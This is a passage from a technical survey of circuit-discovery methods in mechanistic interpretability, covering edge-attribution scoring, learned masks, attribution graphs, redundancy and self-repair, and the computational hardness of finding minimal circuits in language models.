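Researchers still have to turn a list of edge scores into a circuit. Because each edge is scored independently, even exact scores can produce a poor circuit. When the task was to name a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built from exact patching scores performed worse than the best EAP-IG circuit.

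The simplest rule keeps the k edges with the largest scores, but it does not ensure that they connect. An edge into a head is useless if the circuit contains no edge out of that head, and a head with no incoming edges receives only corrupted input. Hanna and colleagues remove these disconnected parts before testing a circuit. On subject–verb agreement, this removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges and reduced its 1,000-edge circuit to 807. EAP had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, although the task depends on that edge.

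Hanna and colleagues instead build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, along with the edge's sender if it isn't already included. This guarantees a path from every component to the output, and it gave more faithful circuits than the top-k rule. It doesn't guarantee a path from the input, so some heads can still lack incoming edges. They rank edges by the absolute value of their scores. Keeping only edges that help the right answer would make the circuit perform better, but it would leave out components such as the negative name movers in IOI.

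### One score for every position

Most of these methods add up an edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt, which can hide important edges. If an edge scores 100 at one token and −100 at another, its total is zero. An edge that matters slightly at many tokens may also outrank one that matters a great deal at a single token.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured both effects on IOI in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%. Ranking edges by the sum of their scores over positions, instead of by their largest score at any one position, changed 17.5%. For comparison, using the same ranking method on different subsets of the data changed less than 4% of the top edges.

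Their remedy scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges for the attention that carries information between positions. To score one of these attention edges, they calculate what a head would output if a single key, value or query took its corrupted value, then multiply the change in output by the gradient. On the greater-than task, position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones to reach the same performance, when an edge is counted once for each position where it appears.

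The method requires a way to match tokens across prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled as the subject. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply the schemas. When they also told it which tokens mattered most to the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so they had to split the IOI prompts into two datasets according to which name came first.

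### Training all the switches together

Learned masks choose edges jointly instead of ranking them one by one. In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues give every edge a switch (the k in the earlier formula for running a circuit) that can take any value between 0 and 1 during training. Gradient descent adjusts all the switches at once to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's while moving most switches towards 0. At the end, each switch becomes 0 or 1. The gradient for each switch depends on the current settings of all the others, so training can account for edges that matter only in combination.

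Learning masks takes more computing power than estimating importance. Bhaskar and colleagues say that EAP is faster than their method on small datasets, and they needed 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs to run their method on CodeLlama-13B. They suggest using EAP first to narrow down the edges. Even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard to interpret.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, introduced DiscoGP, which trains switches on individual weights as well as edges. The switches are either on or off when the model runs, but the backward pass treats them as continuous so that gradient descent can adjust them. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

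- a faithfulness loss, which is low when the circuit gives the full model's answer a high probability;
- a completeness loss, which is low when the model without the circuit gives every candidate answer the same probability;
- a sparsity loss, which is low when few switches are on.

The researcher chooses how much weight to give the last two. DiscoGP found a circuit in GPT-2 small that got every IOI test prompt right with about 2% of the model's edges and 2% of its weights.

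### Do patched circuits fail on their own?

Yu and colleagues argue that circuits found by patching often perform near chance in isolation. They tested each circuit with everything outside it set to zero, then tested the rest of the model with the circuit removed. The table gives the accuracy of circuits found by ACDC and by the edge-only version of DiscoGP, all of which kept about 2.5% to 3% of the edges.

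| Task | ACDC circuit alone | DiscoGP circuit alone | Model without ACDC circuit | Model without DiscoGP circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 85.2% | 95.5% | 54.6% | 21.0% |
| IOI | 51.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 57.5% |
| Factual questions | 0.1% | 96.6% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

The criticism of ACDC holds on two of the tasks. On IOI, its circuit scores barely above the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, and it almost never answers the factual questions correctly. But it does much better than chance on agreement, so the failure isn't general even in this test.

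The test also favours DiscoGP, which trained its switches with zeros in place of the removed parts. ACDC selected its edges using corrupted activations instead of zeros, so it could discard parts that only supply later components with a typical background value.

Yu and colleagues defend using zeros by arguing that corrupted activations still carry too much of the original information. On IOI, the clean and corrupted activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. However, activations can be very similar overall and still differ in the part that determines the answer. When Hanna and colleagues corrupted the whole IOI prompt, GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.80 to 0.03, so the corrupted activations carried almost no information about which name was right.

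In a patching test, the rest of the model can still carry the signal that the next word should be a name. The test therefore shows that a circuit can choose between the names when it is given that signal. It does not show that the circuit can do the whole task alone, and Yu and colleagues' results are good evidence that some circuits can't. DiscoGP's IOI circuit included every MLP block, while the manual analysis had left those blocks running without tracing them.

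Yu and colleagues also say that the model still performs adequately after they remove a circuit found by patching, but their figures barely support this. Removing ACDC's circuit left the model close to chance on both IOI and agreement. ACDC had therefore probably found edges the model needs, although zeroing them may also have done unrelated damage.

DiscoGP's high scores also warrant some caution, because training that rewards the right answer can find a subnetwork that does the task differently from the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a circuit whose outputs match the model's perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them.

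### Regression on observed activations

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds circuits without patching or a backward pass. It records activations over many prompts and predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of earlier components' activations. It minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the circuit's edges.

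Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose circuits are known. Its circuits differed from the known ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP. Missing edges made up 81% of its errors.

The savings matter most for sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, ideally with one meaning per feature. Testing every connection between these features by intervention usually takes too much computation. But correlations can suggest misleading connections. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often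 appear in the same sentences. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also uses learned features, but traces one prompt at a time. It replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the blocks using a large set of sparse features. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. Each feature's direct effect on the input to a later feature is then exactly linear, so a gradient measures it without the errors that affect EAP.

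The result is an attribution graph. *circuit-tracer*, a software library that builds these graphs, calculates the direct effect of every active feature and input token on every later feature and output logit. The graph also has error nodes for the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output. These nodes make the calculation match the original model on that prompt, but they have no interpretation, so the graph doesn't explain any influence that passes through them. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

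Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs don't explain why a head attends to one token and not another, and that they are hard to read when a feature suppresses an output. The Anthropic team found that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

Arora and colleagues trace the model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder, so there are no transcoder errors to account for. They found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when built from the activations of individual neurons than when built from the outputs of the MLP blocks, which mix many neurons together. Earlier comparisons had used those outputs, and many researchers had assumed that neuron circuits would be too large to be useful. With RelP scores, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce its subject–verb agreement almost perfectly.

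A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the reading of these graphs. It starts from the sum of the five highest logits and scores each neuron by its activation times its gradient. By default, it keeps neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of that sum. This cutoff could discard a lot, because 200 neurons just below it could together account for the whole sum. The method then clusters the remaining neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output, and a language model describes each cluster.

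When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes led the model to recommend taking several leftover pills at once. Setting one safety-related cluster to zero raised the share of answers with harmful advice from 28% to 88%. The cluster clearly matters, but setting it to zero also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

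The neuron graphs also hold attention fixed, because ADAG stops gradients from passing through queries and keys. Arora and colleagues say they have not yet studied how neurons affect where heads attend. This is a serious gap for some tasks. In IOI, a graph with fixed attention could show "Mary" reaching the output through the name movers, but not how the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention to that name.

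## Redundancy and interaction between components

Most of the methods described so far score an edge by the effect of changing that edge alone. This works when edges contribute independently, but it fails when one component can compensate for another or when two components only work together.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three types of gate. In each type, several sending components feed one receiver. They add the ADDER gate, in which every sender contributes separately, to the familiar AND and OR gates. They built all three from a toy transformer with two heads, A₁ and A₂. The table shows the receiver's output.

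| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| on | off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here noising A₁ turns it off while A₂ stays on, and denoising A₁ turns it on while A₂ stays off.

| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output from noising A₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in output from denoising A₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising effect minus denoising effect | 1 | −1 | 0 |

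The AND and OR columns show the blind spots of denoising and noising described earlier. Both directions detect the inputs of an ADDER gate.

A greedy search such as ACDC does slightly better on the OR gate, because it tests each edge with its earlier removals still in place. Suppose it tests A₁ first:

1. It turns A₁ off. A₂ is still on, so the output stays at 1 and the search discards A₁.
2. It turns A₂ off. A₁ has already gone, so the output falls to 0 and the search keeps A₂.

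Now suppose it tests A₂ first:

1. It turns A₂ off. A₁ is still on, so the output stays at 1 and the search discards A₂.
2. It turns A₁ off. The output falls to 0 and the search keeps A₁.

The search keeps whichever head it tests last, and either result gets a perfect faithfulness score.

A greedy search that uses denoising has the same problem with an AND gate. It starts with both heads off and turns A₁ on. The output stays at 0, so the search treats A₁ as irrelevant and leaves it on. Turning A₂ on then raises the output to 1, so the search includes only A₂ in the circuit.

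EAP finds neither branch of the OR gate, because both gradients are zero when both heads are on. Learned masks usually keep one branch, because keeping both would make the circuit larger without improving its match to the model. The masks' starting values determine which branch they keep.

### Finding the gates in GPT-2 small

To look for these gates in a real model, Chen and colleagues searched for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only the noising search found it, OR if only the denoising search found it, and ADDER if both did. These labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. A much larger noising circuit would include weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit left out, and the rule would mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore gave both circuits the same number of edges.

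They tested the labels on IOI by removing one or two random edges into the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver, and measuring the change in KL divergence. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more, both consistent with the definitions. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, but the labelling almost guaranteed this because OR edges are defined as ones the noising search did not select.

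The labels also fit the known IOI circuit. The OR gates mostly connected heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates connected heads of different classes, such as an induction head that needed both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, which adds up the contributions of the three name movers.

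Chen and colleagues then combined noising and denoising within each search method:

- ACDC adds the rise in KL divergence on the clean run to the rise on the corrupted run, and compares the total with its threshold.
- EAP adds an edge's score from the clean gradient to its score from the corrupted gradient.
- Edge Pruning trains one set of switches for each direction and averages them, because training for both goals at once can make the gradients interfere.

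The toy OR gate shows why this helps EAP. The gate's slope is 0 when both heads are on and 1 when both are off, so the combined score detects both branches. This may also explain why Hanna and colleagues found such good circuits by averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts.

Chen and colleagues compared the circuits on IOI, greater-than and an agreement task, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit hurt the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that fewer alternative routes remained. The difference was largest for EAP.

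The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and, for each pair, counted the edges that appeared in only one of the two circuits (the Hamming distance). The table shows how much the combined method reduced the average distance on IOI.

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
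| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

EAP gains least because it finds no OR edges under noising, so it never chooses arbitrarily between two branches. These figures measure the reduction in variation, not how much remains. Some of Edge Pruning's improvement may be unrelated to OR gates, since averaging two separately trained masks would even out random differences anyway.

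The combined method barely improved faithfulness, except with EAP. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and they consider their contribution mainly theoretical. A small gain is expected, because one branch of an OR gate is enough to produce its full output. EAP alone misses both branches, so its combined circuits were, as expected, clearly more faithful. The combined method is therefore most useful to someone who wants to know what the model would do if part of the circuit failed.

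### Backup heads and negative heads

The best-known example of redundancy is the group of backup name movers in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They found the eight backups by repeating path patching after the knockout. Before the knockout, four of the backups behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and the last seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

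Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups take over when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

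Even with the eight backup heads included, the circuit was incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing some sets left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference.

The negative name movers compensate in another way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on web text. It usually helps the model, but in IOI the right answer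 is a name copied from the text, so the head lowers the right answer's logit.

When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have much less to suppress. They lower the "Mary" logit less, so the logit difference falls by less than the name movers had contributed. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to the two negative heads and find that the backup heads use a different mechanism.

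*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example of how such opposition distorts ablation results. Suppose one component adds x to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A researcher who relied on the ablation would underestimate the first component's direct contribution by 70%. None of the three gates covers this case, because all their inputs help the receiver.

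### How much of the damage is repaired

Compensation after an ablation is called self-repair, and it also occurs outside GPT-2 and IOI. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it while running automated ablations on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP blocks suppressed the answer less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

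Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They compared how much a head adds directly to the logit of the correct next token with how much that logit falls when they ablate the head. If the head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

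Some of this repair comes from normalisation. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division magnifies the contributions of the other components. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. A few neurons in the last MLP block often did much of the remaining repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten biggest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

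Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. In their view, the parts that seem to step in after an ablation were already responding to the ablated part beforehand. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied their signal gradually. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal from the opposite statement. They found that a later unit's contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

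contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the dose is 0. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the signal weakens. A unit that responded only when the signal was very weak would instead stay level and then rise suddenly. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes. On the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

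The scale also shows why zero ablation, which sets a component's value to 0, can give confusing results. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, so that a value of 4 carries no signal. Setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one. In both cases, this pushes the neuron far towards "false", although the researcher meant to remove its signal.

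A standing response fits the IOI backups, which already contributed 0.57 before the name movers were removed. But Ahmad and colleagues studied their main task at a single token position, and they chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. They also note that their tests don't rule out other smooth curves. So the evidence against a sudden switch is stronger than the evidence that one law covers all self-repair.

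Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit discovery only requires deciding whether a component matters, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. An important head will still stand out if the model repairs part of the damage. Self-repair is more likely to hide borderline components, or components in narrow tasks where the repair is almost complete.

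### Measuring interactions

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. In the toy gates, this term is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER (last row of the second table).

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the interaction was negative for name mover 9.9, as in an OR gate, and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6, as in an AND gate. Neither noising nor denoising ranks all the heads well. Noising undervalues the backup name movers, while denoising gives near-zero scores to duplicate token and previous token heads, which need other heads to be active.

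Interactions are smaller when the clean and corrupted prompts are more alike. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the IOI prompt by swapping the two names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads from noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A researcher can therefore reduce interactions by choosing a closer pair of prompts, but a closer pair also leaves more of the computation unchanged, which the comparison can't reveal.

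Scores for single heads also don't predict what happens when many heads change together. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.7, so the other 118 heads were making the model's answer worse when the circuit was disabled.

Gong and colleagues use interactions to search for backups. Their method, CoAx, measures the effect of ablating each head both in the intact model and with a known set of heads removed, then ranks heads by how much their effect grows. In the OR gate, the effect of ablating A₂ grows from 0 to 1 once A₁ is removed, while an irrelevant head has no effect in either case. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant head.

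On IOI, CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. CoAx's score fell to 40% when Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were removed. The test favours CoAx somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by a similar procedure.

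The evidence from other cases is weaker. CoAx's scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four types of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to know which heads to remove first.

### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

If a group of components is small enough, researchers can test every combination. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In the demonstration that prompted the study, Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether different neurons could also produce it.

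The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, in Qwen3-0.6B. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that had large effects when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The effects were almost perfectly additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects explained 99% of the variation across subsets, and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably.

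Yavuz found that the model needed a steady signal from 12 neurons to answer questions about capitals, but found no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular capital. The neurons' values were nearly the same on all ten questions, and the same neuron had the largest effect each time. Replacing their values with those from other questions changed the margin by about 1% or less. The model's need for these neurons is therefore weaker evidence for a circuit that finds capitals than it first appears.

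The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must first identify Simba and then answer "Scar". Yavuz took activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and patched them into 12 selected neurons. The answer counted as flipped if the model then gave "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar". Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

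| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Fit of the additive model (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Combined effect relative to the sum of single effects | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
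| Pairs with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

The full group of neurons was rarely needed to change the answer, and often two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. On average, the neurons' combined effect was about 20% smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests mild redundancy.

Disjoint subsets don't necessarily mean that the model contains OR gates, because the answer flips whenever the neurons' combined effect passes a threshold. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, with no interaction. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so there are many disjoint pairs of subsets. If it starts at 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a starting margin below 4, but in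 only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

Some of the effect also came simply from disrupting the model, since patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. Yavuz checked the effect of the full groups by having the models write out their answers, but measured the effect of the disjoint subsets only from logits.

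The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model and no model above 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz intervened only at the last token, used one random control group per question, and revised several definitions after pilot runs. Rounding errors of up to 0.5 logits may have hidden weak interactions in the second experiment. The biggest limitation is how Yavuz chose the neurons. Each of the 12 had to show a large measured or estimated effect on its own, so a neuron with a perfect backup would probably have been excluded. The scarcity of interactions among these neurons is therefore weak evidence of how common interactions are in the rest of the model.

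## The smallest circuit and the cost of finding it

Backups can make a search discard parts that matter. Parts that cancel each other out cause the opposite error, in which the search keeps parts the circuit doesn't need. A circuit can therefore pass every single-part test and still be larger than necessary.

### Two heads that cancel

Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference, another subtracts 2, and the rest of the model contributes 3. A circuit counts as faithful here if its logit difference is within 1 of the full model's.

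| Heads removed | Logit difference | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| The adding head | 1 | No |
| The subtracting head | 5 | No |
| Both | 3 | Yes |

A search that removes one head at a time keeps both the adding head and the subtracting head, whatever order it tests them in. Repeating the search doesn't help, because each test gives the same result. A search that rejects a removal only when it lowers the logit difference does worse. It removes the subtracting head, which raises the logit difference to 5, and then keeps the adding head because removing it would lower the logit difference to 3.

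It is unclear whether a circuit should leave out two heads whose effects cancel. If they cancel on every prompt, they don't help explain the answer, but heads that cancel on the test prompts may not cancel on others. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, the negative name movers partly cancel the name movers, yet one of the negative heads is useful on ordinary text.

### Four kinds of minimality

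*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four kinds of minimality and illustrates them with a toy network. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. Component v₁ outputs x₂, while v₂ and v₃ each output x₁. Components v₄ and v₅ each output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when the inputs differ, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs by XOR. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the result is always x₂.

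| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal example still contains a cancelling pair. The subset-minimal example has no smaller faithful circuit inside it, but a smaller one exists elsewhere in the network.

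The stronger properties are much harder to check. Removing each head individually from the 26-head IOI circuit takes 26 tests, while testing every subset takes about 67 million. Looser definitions can also mislead. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by the IOI paper's definitions even though a smaller circuit also meets all three.

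### How hard the search is

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the size of the network. They considered MLPs and treated single neurons as the parts of a circuit. A sufficient circuit must give exactly the same output as the whole network when every other neuron is removed. The local version of each problem requires this on a given input, and the global version on every possible input.

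Their results use these classes of problem:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
- **NP** contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- **coNP** contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a counterexample in polynomial time.
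- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains problems that ask whether some choice works in every possible case, such as one circuit for all inputs.
- **#P** contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems.
- **FPT** contains the problems that become tractable when a chosen quantity, such as the circuit's size, is small.
- **W[1]** contains FPT and, most experts believe, harder problems that stay intractable even when the chosen quantity is small.

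A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The conclusions about intractability depend on P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

| Task | One given input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
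| Find at most k neurons whose patching produces another input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that include a part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any k neurons from a group changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits with at most k neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | P | Open |

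The proof for sufficient circuits starts from a known hard problem, which is to decide whether a group contains k people who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues turn the group into a network:

1. One input neuron switches on a neuron for every person.
2. Each pair of acquaintances has a neuron that switches on only if both people's neurons are on.
3. The output neuron switches on if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are on, which is the number of pairs among k people.

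This network has a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exactly when k people in the group all know each other. For k = 3, the circuit has eight neurons: three for people, three for pairs, the input and the output. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore solve the original problem too.

The network has only four layers, so the problem stays hard in shallow networks. It is also W[1]-hard even when the circuit's size and the network's depth and largest weight are all small. The problem is therefore unlikely to be in FPT, which would have offered a way around the rapid growth in the number of candidate circuits.

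Even approximate answers are hard to guarantee. No fast algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, or get as close to its size as the user likes. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out algorithms that are only usually correct or only usually fast. For patching, they rule out a guarantee of any constant multiple of the smallest size, but they don't rule out a guarantee of, say, twice the smallest size for sufficient circuits.

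They leave an important case open. If the circuit can be any size, a fast method for finding a subset-minimal one might still exist.

### What a fast search can guarantee

The quasi-minimal problem is tractable because a binary search solves it. The researcher lists the neurons in some order and considers removing the first, the first two, and so on. Removing none leaves the output unchanged and removing all of them changes it, so at some point removing one more neuron must break the circuit. The search tests the midpoint of the list, keeps a half where this must happen, and repeats until it has a working circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it.

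For the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, this would take about 15 tests. But the guarantee covers only one edge, and the rest of the circuit could be useless. Ranking the edges by attribution score first should give a smaller circuit. A researcher who ranks edges this way and keeps the shortest list that passes a faithfulness test still gets a guarantee about only one edge.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is also suited to quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why it finds useful structure but often keeps unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues show that a single greedy pass doesn't even guarantee local minimality. Suppose the full logit difference is 3, head A contributes 1.5 and head B contributes −1, with the same tolerance of 1 as before. The search tests A first and keeps it, because removing it would lower the difference to 1.5, which is outside the tolerance. It then removes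 B, which raises the difference to 4. Removing A would now lower the difference to 2.5, which is within the tolerance, but A stays in the circuit because the search doesn't test it again.

Repeated passes until nothing more can go do guarantee local minimality, but the result could still contain a cancelling pair.

### Are trained models hard cases?

A hardness proof shows only that the smallest circuit is hard to find in some networks. Language models aren't trained to encode an arbitrary web of acquaintances, so some real cases may be easy. If the effects of all the components were additive and had the same sign, keeping the components with the largest effects would give the smallest circuit. The effects of the neurons that Yavuz tested on questions about capitals were close to additive, although Yavuz had chosen those neurons for their large individual effects.

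Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce structure that makes circuits easier to find. Redundancy, for instance, could make sufficient circuits more common, though it would also leave more competing explanations. They think the available evidence is against this, because existing heuristics often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. This evidence is indirect, since a poor heuristic can fail even on an easy problem.

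NP-complete problems aren't always hard in practice. Researchers could translate the local version of the sufficient-circuit problem into a Boolean satisfiability problem, for which good solvers exist. They could also test every combination within a small group of components, as Yavuz did, but exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated circuits in small MLPs trained to act as logic gates, and even there it tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

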